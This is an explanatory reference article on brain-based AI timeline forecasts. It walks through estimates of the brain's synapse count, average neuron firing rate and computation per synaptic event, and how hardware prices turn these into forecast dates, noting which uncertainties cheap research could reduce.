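# Cheap research questions about brain computation and hardware prices in AI timeline forecasting

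## From the human brain to a date: the calculation and its inputs

"AI timelines" are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will be able to do what people can do. Some forecasters start from the brain. They treat it as a computer, estimate how much computing power would do the same work, and then estimate when that much power will be cheap enough for someone to use. The calculation is a short multiplication of a few numbers from neuroscience and a few from the market for computer chips, and most of these numbers are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Since 2015, forecasters have also asked which of them a modest amount of work could make more precise.

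### Neurons, spikes and FLOP/s

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, the cells that do most of its signalling. A neuron receives signals mainly through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along one long fibre called the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different on its two sides, which produces a voltage. If incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called a spike, runs down the axon to its many endings, each of which meets another cell at a junction called a synapse. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals (neurotransmitters) that drift across a narrow gap and slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Release is partly random, and at some synapses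 fewer than one spike in ten releases anything. Neuroscientists summarise the expected size of the effect in a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience.

Most estimates of the brain's computing power count the arrivals of spikes at synapses. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) calls each arrival a "spike through synapse" in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A typical neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so each spike produces thousands of these events.

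Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the machine stores in something like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. In 2020 a V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000, could reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with a budget of about $1 billion, reached about 4 × 10¹⁷. A brain-compute estimate is the number of FLOP/s that would be enough, with the right software, to do what the brain does. Making such an estimate does not require believing that neurons do arithmetic.

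FLOP/s measures only how fast a machine does arithmetic. A machine that cannot store its data, or cannot move it fast enough, leaves its arithmetic units idle. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory that the synaptic weights required, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep every FLOP/s in use, so nobody can tell from his numbers which actual machine would be sufficient.

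### Why Moravec and Kurzweil looked at prices

The classic forecast of this kind is Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the computing requirements of vision programs that do roughly the work of the retina and scaled them up to the size of the whole brain. This gave 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second, an older measure of speed). The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that. But he argued that nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he projected from the price trend would happen in the 2020s.

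Moravec expected the software to arrive at the same time as the cheap hardware because, on his reading of the field's history, AI had lacked computing power all along. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers, whose budgets had shrunk, kept working with about 1 MIPS. From 1990 the power available to an individual AI program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read text, recognised speech and steered vehicles began to work.

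This was a minority view when he formed it. In Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that AI lacked theoretical advances ("2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins"). The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in an exchange of letters, Hanson and Moravec (1998). He asked whether, if progress depends on the median researcher's computer, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing all the rest. The question is fair, because Moravec's history shows that hardware and results rose together after 1990 but not how much of the improvement in results came from better hardware.

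The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar date with a different estimate of the brain's computation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. In *AI escape velocity*, a later interview with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, he gives a figure of about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar for the latest machine on a chart that runs to 2023. At that price, $1,000 buys 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about 1/75 of what he forecast.

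In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts, a research project on forecasting AI, reconstructs Kurzweil's argument that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient." He expected the software to come from studying the brain, since scanning resolution and the databases of brain models were both improving exponentially. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil shows that such knowledge grows fast in some sense but never compares its speed with that of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would arrive in time.

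### The multiplication

With the history stripped away, the calculation has four steps:

- synapses × firing rate = spikes through synapses per second
- spikes through synapses per second × FLOP per spike through synapse = FLOP/s
- FLOP/s × price per FLOP/s = cost of the hardware now
- date = now + (years per tenfold fall in price) × log₁₀(cost now ÷ affordable cost)

The baseline uses Carlsmith's ranges, starting with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. His average firing rate is 0.1 to 1 spike per second (Hz), mainly because the brain's energy supply could not sustain much more. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, as his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), explains. One FLOP is enough for the simplest model, in which the computer adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The range extends to 100 FLOP to leave room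 for whatever that model misses. The last two rows of the table are an illustration using the V100's 2020 price ($10⁻¹⁰ per FLOP/s), Moravec's threshold of $1,000, and AI Impacts' 2015 estimate that prices fall tenfold every four years.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 Hz | 1 Hz |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per spike through synapse | 1 | 100 |
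| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Cost at the V100's price | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Year in which the cost reaches $1,000 | 2020 | 2036 |

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so their uncertainties add when measured in orders of magnitude. Synapse count and firing rate each contribute one order of magnitude, and FLOP per spike through a synapse contributes two. At four years per order of magnitude, the total uncertainty is sixteen years, half of it from FLOP per spike. Because the date depends on the logarithm of each input, small errors have little effect. If the brain turned out to have twice as many synapses as previously thought, the date would move by about fourteen months.

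The table's extremes require every input to be at the same end of its range, which is less likely than a mixture if the errors are independent. They may not be fully independent, because every spike at every synapse uses energy, and Carlsmith notes that the brain's energy budget might rule out some combinations of a high synapse count with a high firing rate. His ranges also don't cover everything he considers possible. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the probability that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%, without saying how far below.

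The calculation also depends on what counts as "affordable", which has nothing to do with neuroscience. In a post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2015) estimated that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth about $1 million, so somebody would build it long before the price fell to Moravec's threshold of $1,000. Her threshold is three orders of magnitude higher than his, and using it moves the high end of the table about twelve years earlier, from 2036 to 2024. She could not work out why Moravec had set his so low, since a $1,000 machine that works forty hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour.

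### Hardware is not software, and running is not training

This calculation gives a date only for hardware, and adequate hardware may not be enough to reproduce what a brain does. The roundworm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons, and simulating that many takes little computing power. Biologists have had the map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Even Kurzweil, in Edge's *The Singularity*, called the software the more controversial half of his forecast.

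Machine learning makes the objection more exact. The multiplication gives the computing speed needed to *run* a system that performs like a brain, but developers must first *train* the system by running it an enormous number of times while adjusting its parameters. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Moravec had seen part of this in 1998, when he imagined big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, that would do the learning once and copy the results. The compute needed to run a system still matters to a forecast that accounts for training, because a system that takes more compute to run also takes more to train. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model uses brain-compute estimates in this way, as one input to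 its estimate of training compute.

Studying the brain also can't establish the minimum computation a machine would need. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge with only one existing bridge to look at. Counting its bricks shows that a certain number is enough, but not how few would do. Evolution had constraints that engineers do not have, and a machine could turn out to need far less computation than the brain's mechanisms suggest.

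Grace explained why the date of brain-equivalent hardware matters by considering two extreme cases. If the brain relies on simple algorithms, human-level AI should appear soon after someone can afford the hardware. If it relies on algorithmic secrets that nobody has found, the hardware date is almost irrelevant. She thought the truth probably lay in between, which would make the arrival of brain-equivalent hardware an unusually likely time for human-level AI, though far from a certain one. If forecasters knew that such hardware had arrived long ago without leading to human-level AI, they could rule out the view that hardware is nearly all that matters, and might expect a longer wait.

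### From $2 to $700 billion an hour

In 2015, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* estimated that hardware equivalent to the brain in FLOP/s cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour, a range so wide that it is hard to use. The page takes the brain to perform between 10¹³·⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s and hardware to cost about $3 × 10⁻⁹ per FLOP/s. Multiplying the two gives a purchase price between about $100,000 and $3 × 10¹⁶, and spreading that over five years of continuous use, or about 44,000 hours, gives the hourly figures.

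The calculation uses a single price for computing, so the whole spread of eleven and a half orders of magnitude comes from the estimates of the brain's computation. Grace's post gives the sources of these estimates. Moravec's figure, converted from MIPS, is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which cost $3 an hour at her slightly rounder prices. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cost $1,000 an hour. The highest estimate comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who in 2008 estimated what it would take to emulate a human brain in software at different levels of detail. Participants in their workshop found three levels most plausible, which required 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The least detailed of these represents neurons and their spikes. The most detailed, which cost $1 trillion an hour, includes the chemistry of metabolism.

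These people were not all measuring the same thing. Moravec wanted efficient programs that imitate what large groups of neurons do together, while Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to know how faithfully a computer must copy the brain's parts. AI Impacts (2015) listed published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ without trying to decide between them. It says that it had not investigated the matter in detail and that some of the figures did not look credible even on the surface.

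The estimates gave dates spread over nearly half a century. Grace asked when, under each estimate, the hardware would cost no more than a person at $100 an hour. By Moravec's estimate this had happened in about 2009, by Kurzweil's it would happen about four years after she wrote, and Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels gave dates from 2027 to 2055. Carlsmith's baseline range, published in 2020, spans four orders of magnitude instead of eleven and a half. A good part of that improvement seems to have come from asking a more precise question (how much computation is enough to perform the brain's tasks, by any method?) and from reading and interviewing more than thirty experts, without any new measurement of a brain.

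### Which questions looked cheap

Finding this kind of improvement was close to AI Impacts' stated purpose. According to a description hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, the project identifies cost-effective research that might shed light on the future of AI, and carries some of it out. In early 2015 it was producing lists of such research. AI Impacts' *Research problems* records that Grace posted one on 11 February, after a workshop on futures with many competing AI systems. Two weeks later AI Impacts published *Possible Empirical Investigations* (2015), a list of questions that had come up in its work, bore on its forecasts and "might be (relatively) cheap to resolve". In a companion article, it put guessed hours and value scores beside its projects.

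The list is mostly about the history of AI research and what goes into it, rather than synapses and chip prices. It includes questions about the past and present size of the field, the ratio of spending on hardware to spending on researchers, and how long earlier technological projects with clear long-term goals took. Another question is how much of the progress on benchmark problems such as chess is due to better hardware rather than better software. The only question that mentions neuroscience is whether discoveries about the brain have contributed much to AI in the past (AI Impacts' impression was that they had not).

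The questions about the brain and about hardware appear elsewhere, as remarks in the pages that give the estimates. Several are in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), which measures how much the brain communicates, in traversed edges per second, instead of how much it computes. One concerns the first line of the multiplication, which needs the average firing rate *at synapses*, although everyone uses the average rate *of neurons*. The two averages differ if neurons that fire faster tend to have more synapses, or fewer, and AI Impacts says only that this could be investigated further. The same page suggests measuring how much information a spike carries. It also notes that custom chips could make forecasts based on the prices of ordinary computers too late, and that nobody on the project had looked into this. The page on hardware costs warns that it may have left out substantial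 costs.

AI Impacts did not define "cheap", and the remarks would take very different amounts of work to follow up. This reference sorts them into three classes of its own, based on the time needed. A *desk check* takes days of reading and arithmetic. For example, AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* derives an average of about 0.3 Hz for the whole brain from published figures for the energy use and volume of the cortex, though without much confidence in the result. A *reanalysis* takes weeks or months with public data or simulation. Comparing neurons' firing rates with their synapse counts would take roughly that long, if the right recordings exist. A *new experiment* takes years of new measurement. Resolving the largest uncertainty in the baseline, the FLOP behind each spike through a synapse, would at least partly require new experiments, because neuroscientists have no reliable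 way to record all of a living neuron's inputs together with its output.

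## How often neurons fire

Popular accounts give much higher firing rates than AI timeline forecasts do. In 2015 AI Impacts collected figures from websites and magazines. A neuroscientist answering a reader's question gave a range from under 1 Hz to about 200 Hz, a website about memory gave 5 to 50 Hz, and *MIT Technology Review* gave about 100 Hz. AI Impacts' best guess was 0.1 to 2 Hz. If prices fall tenfold every four years, assuming 100 Hz instead of 1 Hz moves the forecast date of affordable hardware eight years later.

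Some neurons do sometimes fire as fast as the popular figures suggest. After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for 1 to 2 milliseconds and needs an unusually strong stimulus for a little longer, so its maximum rate is between 250 and 1,000 Hz. In monkeys working on a task, neurons can reach 100 Hz for short periods. But the multiplication requires an average over all neurons and all moments, including the many neurons that are barely firing. The popular sources gave no references, so it is hard to tell whether their figures are averages or the rates of busy neurons.

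Researchers can estimate the average firing rate by calculating how many spikes the brain's energy supply could support, or by recording from neurons and counting their spikes.

### How many spikes the cortex can afford

AI Impacts relied on the energy estimate in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003), which covers the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Cells power most of their work with ATP, a molecule that they make using the energy in glucose. After a spike, sodium-potassium pumps in the cell membrane use ATP to move ions back across it. Lennie worked out how much ATP the cortex makes, subtracted the amount used for other things, and divided the remainder by the amount needed for one spike.

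| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight of the neocortex (190,000 mm² × 2.5 mm, at 1 g per cm³) | 475 g |
| Glucose use | 0.40 micromoles per gram per minute |
| ATP made, at 30 molecules per molecule of glucose | 3.4 × 10²¹ per minute |
| ATP used by the ion pumps (about half) | 1.7 × 10²¹ per minute |
| ATP needed to hold cells at their resting voltage | 1.3 × 10²¹ per minute |
| ATP left for spikes | 3.9 × 10²⁰ per minute |
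| Pumping cost of one spike | 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP |
| Neurons in the neocortex | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Average firing rate | 0.16 Hz |

The glucose figure comes from brain scans of living people. The pumps' share comes from experiments with ouabain, a drug that blocks the pumps and lowers energy use by about 50%. The pumps use most of their ATP to keep each cell's resting voltage steady, which leaves less than a quarter for spikes.

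Lennie estimated the energy used by a spike by scaling up an energy budget that David Attwell and Simon Laughlin had made for the rat brain. He assumed that an average human cortical neuron has 17,500 synapses, with axon branches and dendrites 2.5 times as long as a rodent's. On these figures, a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's. About half of the energy is used at the receiving synapses and a third along the axon. The total is 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per spike. Lennie's final division uses a slightly lower figure, which AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) treats as a small error. The lower figure looks deliberate, because the difference matches the energy used to move calcium and recycle neurotransmitter, which Lennie did not attribute to the sodium-potassium pumps.

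The subtraction is the weak point because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either one changes the estimated firing rate a lot. Published values for the pumps' share run from 40% to 60%, which gives firing rates from 0.02 to 0.30 Hz. The highest published figure for glucose use, 0.60 micromoles, gives 0.51 Hz. Other inputs matter less. For example, if 80% of spikes failed to release neurotransmitter at a synapse, instead of the 50% Lennie assumed, the rate would rise to 0.24 Hz.

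Lennie also set five uncertain inputs at once to values that favour frequent spikes, and got 0.94 Hz. This is probably why AI Impacts thought the cortical average was unlikely to be much more than 1 Hz. But the same arithmetic gives about 1.3 Hz with a glucose figure of 0.60 instead of the 0.50 he used here, so 0.94 Hz isn't a strict limit.

The average firing rate cannot be much higher, because the brain could not supply the energy. At 1.8 Hz the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and even at the lowest plausible energy per spike it would reach that level at 3.1 Hz. An average of 13 Hz would take more energy than the whole body uses, and 100 Hz would take 79 times the cortex's normal supply. The energy argument therefore rules out the popular figures as averages much more convincingly than it establishes 0.16 Hz.

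### Later energy budgets

Yu, Herman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*, estimated that neurons in the human cortex fire at about 1.2 Hz when people are awake and resting. This is more than seven times Lennie's earlier estimate and roughly a quarter of the rate in rats. To get it, they added up the energy used by neurons and their supporting cells, based on anatomy and electrical recordings, with separate data for humans and rats. They compared the totals with measured glucose use and with magnetic resonance measurements that follow carbon-13 through the brain's chemistry.

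Much of the disagreement with Lennie seems to be about how much energy is available for spikes. Yu and colleagues attribute about 70% of the cortex's energy use to signalling, while Lennie attributes only about 13% to spikes. If all of that 70% went to spikes, and each spike used as much energy as Lennie estimates, the cortex could sustain a firing rate of about 0.9 Hz. AI Impacts noticed in 2015 that other researchers gave spikes a much larger share than Lennie did. It calculated that even if spikes used nearly all the brain's energy, Lennie's rate would be too low by a factor of only eight, so the actual rate would be about 1.3 Hz.

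The estimated energy per spike may also need revision. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that four times the theoretical minimum of sodium enters a neuron during a spike. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, later measurements found only 25% more than the minimum. Sending a spike along the axon and dendrites would then take about a third as much energy, but this raises Lennie's rate only from 0.16 to about 0.22 Hz, because synapses use most of the energy per spike in his estimate. The same review says that earlier energy budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the packets that hold neurotransmitter, which would lower the rate again.

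There is also some reason to doubt the scaling from rats to humans, in which AI Impacts had little confidence. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026) reviews evidence that one type of inhibitory neuron leaks fewer ions in humans than in rodents and so needs less energy at rest. If the whole cortex used a fifth less energy to maintain its resting voltage than Lennie thought, the energy saved would raise his estimate of the firing rate to about 0.26 Hz. But the review covers only a minority of cortical neurons, and Lennie warns in his error analysis that he may have underestimated the energy used at rest.

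None of these corrections alone brings Lennie's estimate to 1.2 Hz. I still give the later figure more weight, because Yu and colleagues used human data where they could and checked their budget against several kinds of measurement.

The 1.2 Hz figure is still an inference from chemistry, not a count of spikes. *A 3D atlas of functional human brain energetic connectome* (Yu, Akif and colleagues, 2022) extends the same group's approach to map energy use across the human cortex, using cell densities from stained tissue and synapse densities from brain scans.

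### From the cortex to the whole brain

AI Impacts wanted a rate for the whole brain, so it assumed that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume multiplied by its firing rate. The reasoning was that the cost of a spike grows with a neuron's surface area, which should roughly follow its volume. It took the cortex to have 80% of the brain's volume and 44% of its energy use:

- 0.44 = 0.8 × 0.16 ÷ whole-brain rate, so the whole-brain rate is 0.29 Hz
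- with a cortical rate of 1 Hz as the high case, the whole-brain rate is 1.82 Hz

The two percentages are inconsistent because they assume different cortex sizes. The 80% comes from a 1981 measurement of a single brain, while Lennie calculated the 44% from a cortex about half that size, or 37% of the brain by weight. Replacing the 80% with his 37% in the formula gives 0.13 Hz, or 0.84 Hz in the high case. Using the larger volume throughout gives nearly the same answer, because the cortex's share of energy then rises too. With matching inputs, the brain as a whole comes out slightly less active than the cortex instead of nearly twice as active. Finding this inconsistency takes an afternoon with the two sources.

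A larger problem is that the formula averages over tissue, while AI Impacts wanted an average over neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared glucose use with neuron counts in six species of rodents and primates. About 80% of the brain's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with many small cells. A neuron in the cerebral cortex used nearly twenty times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. In humans, the cortex has about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

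The cerebellar neurons' low energy use could mean that they fire rarely or that each spike uses very little energy. The whole-brain average firing rate depends heavily on which is true. If these neurons fired at 5 Hz, the average would be at least 4 Hz whatever the cortex did. If they fired at 0.1 Hz, the average would be below 0.3 Hz even with the cortex at 1 Hz.

A brain-compute estimate counts spikes arriving at synapses, and AI Impacts thought the cortex had between a third and most of the brain's synapses. The cortex's firing rate therefore matters more than its share of neurons suggests, and more still if its more active neurons have more synapses. The cortical rate is thus a better input to such an estimate than the extrapolated rate.

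### The neurons that electrodes miss

Recordings have given higher firing rates than Lennie's energy-based estimate, which AI Impacts attributes to how researchers choose neurons. For decades, experimenters lowered a metal electrode slowly through the cortex until it picked up clear spikes, so they tended to miss quiet neurons. AI Impacts cited a review's estimate that at least 90% of neurons are too quiet to detect, and concluded that many recorded averages were about ten times too high. Dividing the recorded averages of 3 to 9 Hz for cat visual cortex and 14 to 18 Hz for macaque visual cortex by ten gave roughly 0.3 to 1.8 Hz, in line with that estimate.

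A tenfold correction makes sense if nine in ten neurons almost never fire and electrodes sample only the remaining tenth. Researchers can test this by pressing a glass pipette against one cell at a time, which lets them find cells by contact whether or not they fire. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador, 2008) reports recordings made this way from 145 neurons in awake rats. With no sound playing, the median rate was 2.8 Hz and the mean was 4.9 Hz. Half of all the spikes came from 23 of the neurons, about 16%.

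Because this distribution is lopsided, most neurons can be quiet while the average rate stays fairly high. The total number of spikes is the mean rate times the number of neurons. Using the median, the rate of a typical neuron, would give too small a total because it is lower than the mean.

Similar recordings from mice show few silent cells. In a data set that Levenstein and Okun (2022) discuss in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, only 14 of 106 neurons fired less than once in a hundred seconds. The neurons were in the part of the cortex that processes signals from the whiskers. Levenstein and Okun fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for skewed quantities, to the other neurons. The curve's mean is about 8.5 Hz, and including the silent neurons lowers the average to a little over 7 Hz. Levenstein and Okun conclude that the supposed mass of silent neurons,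 the brain's "dark matter", is a "non-problem" because most of these cells fire, but slowly.

They also compared these data with public recordings from Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites. Experimenters insert these probes without searching for active cells, but software still has trouble identifying neurons that fire only a few spikes. The slower half of the neurons produced 8.7% of the spikes in the Neuropixels data and 4.1% in the pipette data. Anatomical estimates suggest that the probes should have found about twice as many neurons as they did.

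These numbers allow a rough correction. Suppose a probe identifies 100 neurons that fire at an average of 5 Hz, or 500 spikes per second. Spikes that the software cannot assign to a neuron typically add 20% to 50%, for a total of 600 to 750. Dividing by 200 neurons, to include the 100 that the probe missed, gives an average of 3 to 3.75 Hz, so the original figure was too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. If the missed neurons were all silent, the factor would be two. Older metal electrodes probably need a larger correction, but a factor of ten is far too large for modern probes in the cortex.

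The estimate that up to 90% of neurons are silent may be about right in some brain regions. In *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration*, 163 of 190 pipette recordings from one layer of the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, came from silent neurons. *Contributions of action potentials to scalp EEG*, from 2025, still gives that estimate for the whole brain, with an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 Hz.

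Rodent rates do not apply directly to humans because, as Lennie notes, human cortex uses about a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex, and each human spike takes more energy. But the rat recordings can test the later energy budget by Yu and colleagues, which puts the human rate at about a quarter of the rat's. That implies nearly 5 Hz for rats, and Hromádka and colleagues measured 4.9 Hz. The match may be partly luck, since the recordings come from a single region, but if Lennie's 0.16 Hz is right, human neurons fire thirty times less often than these rat neurons.

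### Recordings from people

Researchers can record from single neurons in people only during or around medical treatment, often for epilepsy. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* summarises these recordings. Average rates in the cortex are typically 0.1 to 1.4 Hz, though some studies report 4 to 7 Hz. Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers detect spikes and assign them to neurons. One study of sleeping patients found about 0.3 Hz for pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons, and 2 Hz for inhibitory ones. If there are four excitatory neurons for each inhibitory one, a common approximation, the average across both types is about 0.6 Hz. If the electrodes missed half of the neurons and those neurons were silent, the average would be about 0.3 Hz.

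A larger data set gives higher numbers. In *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta*, electrodes recorded 1,854 units from the hippocampus and several other regions while patients did memory tasks in a virtual environment. The median rate was 2.0 Hz. The rates followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of fast neurons, so the mean must be higher. In the hippocampus, where the median was 1.6 Hz, the spread of the middle half of the units implies a mean of about 5 Hz. But some of these units combine spikes from several neurons, and the electrodes could not detect silent neurons, so the true average is lower.

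Neuropixels probes should eventually give a better estimate of how often neurons fire, and surgeons have begun to use them in people. *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* (2026) reports recordings through the depth of the cortex during awake epilepsy surgery, using probes with 384 active recording sites each. The recordings came from tissue that surgeons then removed as part of the treatment, so the activity may not be typical of a healthy brain.

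### What a reanalysis would cost

Two public collections would be good places to start. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, has released Neuropixels recordings from many mice, including the ones that Levenstein and Okun used. A smaller set of human Neuropixels recordings is available from the data repository Dryad. To get a mean that includes the quiet neurons, an analyst would count every spike, including those that the software could not assign to a neuron, and divide by an anatomical estimate of the number of neurons within the probe's reach.

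The main problem is that researchers often have good reasons to discard data from neurons that rarely fire. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode*, a 2026 study of probe design, reused the Dryad recordings but left out one patient whose neurons fired very little. *Active cortical networks promote shunting fast synaptic inhibition in vivo* used another Allen Institute data set and excluded neurons that fired below 0.1 Hz in response to stimulation. These exclusions matter little for the questions those studies addressed, but they would bias an average firing rate upwards, so the analyst would have to go back to the unfiltered data.

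This might take a month or two for someone who already works with such recordings, which makes it a reanalysis rather than a desk check. That is a guess based on similar work. Levenstein and Okun, a team of two, made much of the necessary comparison for mice as part of a review article. The estimate for humans would be weak, because the probe-design study had only two patients and one was under general anaesthesia, which can reduce cortical firing by more than 80%. A reliable human average would need new recordings from more people, and from the cerebellum as well as the cortex.

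Since 2015 the plausible range has moved more than it has narrowed. AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 Hz covered a factor of twenty, and Carlsmith's 2020 range of 0.1 to 1 Hz a factor of ten. For the human cortex, the evidence now fits about 0.3 to 3 Hz better. The lower end comes from recordings of sleeping patients, adjusted for missed neurons, and the upper end is the rate at which spikes would use all the brain's energy even if each one used little. The estimate by Yu and colleagues is near the middle. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, a 2025 article, also gives a figure near the middle, roughly 1 Hz for the whole brain, which it derives from the brain's power consumption. The new range is as wide as Carlsmith's but centred about three times higher, which moves the hardware date about two years later. If a reanalysis could establish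 the rate to within a factor of two either way, the uncertainty that the rate adds to that date would fall from four years to a little over two.

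## How many synapses there are and what each one transmits

Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain. A synapse is a few hundred nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see it clearly, and at that magnification one image covers very little tissue. So they count the synapses in small samples, work out the number per cubic millimetre, and multiply by the volume of the brain region the samples came from.

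### A few hundred synapses, multiplied

In *Stereology of Neuronal Connections*, Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003) applied this method to the brains of five young men. To measure the volume of the neocortex, they cut one hemisphere of each brain into slices, laid a transparent grid of points over each slice, and counted the points that landed on cortex. Each point stands for a known area, so multiplying the count by that area and by the slice thickness gives the volume.

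To measure the density, they took two small blocks of tissue from each of four regions and cut them into sections less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick. Counting every synapse visible in a section would give too high a number, because a large synapse extends through more sections than a small one. They compared neighbouring sections instead and counted only the synapses that appeared in one but not in the other. Each synapse ends only once in a given direction, so large and small ones have the same chance of being in the count. They also corrected for shrinkage, since preparing the tissue had reduced its volume by 22%. The result was:

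- 2.8 × 10⁸ synapses per mm³ × 590,000 mm³ = 1.65 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or 165 trillion

The average count behind this total was 288 synapses per hemisphere, from roughly a millionth of a cubic millimetre of tissue. Because the samples were so small, estimates for single regions varied a lot. In the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, the density ranged from 1.6 × 10⁸ synapses per cubic millimetre in one man to 6.1 × 10⁸ in another. Whole-brain totals varied less, from 130 to 193 trillion. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) gives an average of 164 trillion and attributes about two-thirds of the variance between brains to imprecise measurement. It also reports a test of whether synapses disappear between death and preservation. In five large animals, a two-day delay lowered the density by only 3.9%, which was not statistically significant.

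### The whole brain and the figure of 700 trillion

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) estimates that the whole brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. It starts with 1.4 × 10¹⁴ for the neocortex and, without a convincing synapse density for the rest of the brain, scales up in two ways. If synapses are proportional to volume, and the neocortex is 80% of the brain, the total is 1.8 × 10¹⁴. If they are proportional to energy use, and the neocortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, the total is 3.2 × 10¹⁴.

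The 80% is the same doubtful percentage that AI Impacts used for firing rates. With Lennie's 37%, the volume method gives 3.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses. But volume is a poor guide to the number of synapses, because much of the brain is white matter, which consists mainly of axons that form their synapses elsewhere. The number of neurons is also a poor guide, because most neurons outside the cortex are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive only a handful of synapses each. At five each, 70 billion granule cells would receive 0.35 trillion synapses, a negligible addition. The much larger Purkinje cells, also in the cerebellum, have up to 200,000 each.

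In 2015, AI Impacts found a figure of 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses on Wikipedia that probably came from ignoring this difference between neurons. The Wikipedia article multiplied 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each. It cited a 2005 article by D. Drachman in the journal *Neurology*, where 7,000 is the average for the 20 billion neurons of the neocortex. Someone had apparently applied that average to the whole brain, which made the total two to four times higher than AI Impacts' own estimate.

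Drachman's article contains another inconsistency. *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, quotes the article as giving 150 trillion synapses for the cortex, or "about a trillion synapses per cubic centimeter". Those figures imply a cortical volume of 150 cm³, about a quarter of what Tang and colleagues measured.

Another high figure, 3.6 × 10¹⁴ for the cortex alone, assumes an average of 29,800 synapses per neuron. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* notes that this average is not in the source cited for it. The average may describe large neurons rather than typical ones. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* reports that one pyramidal cell can form about 30,000 synapses, but that the entire cortex has only about 100 trillion dendritic spines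 (the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses), or roughly 6,000 per neuron.

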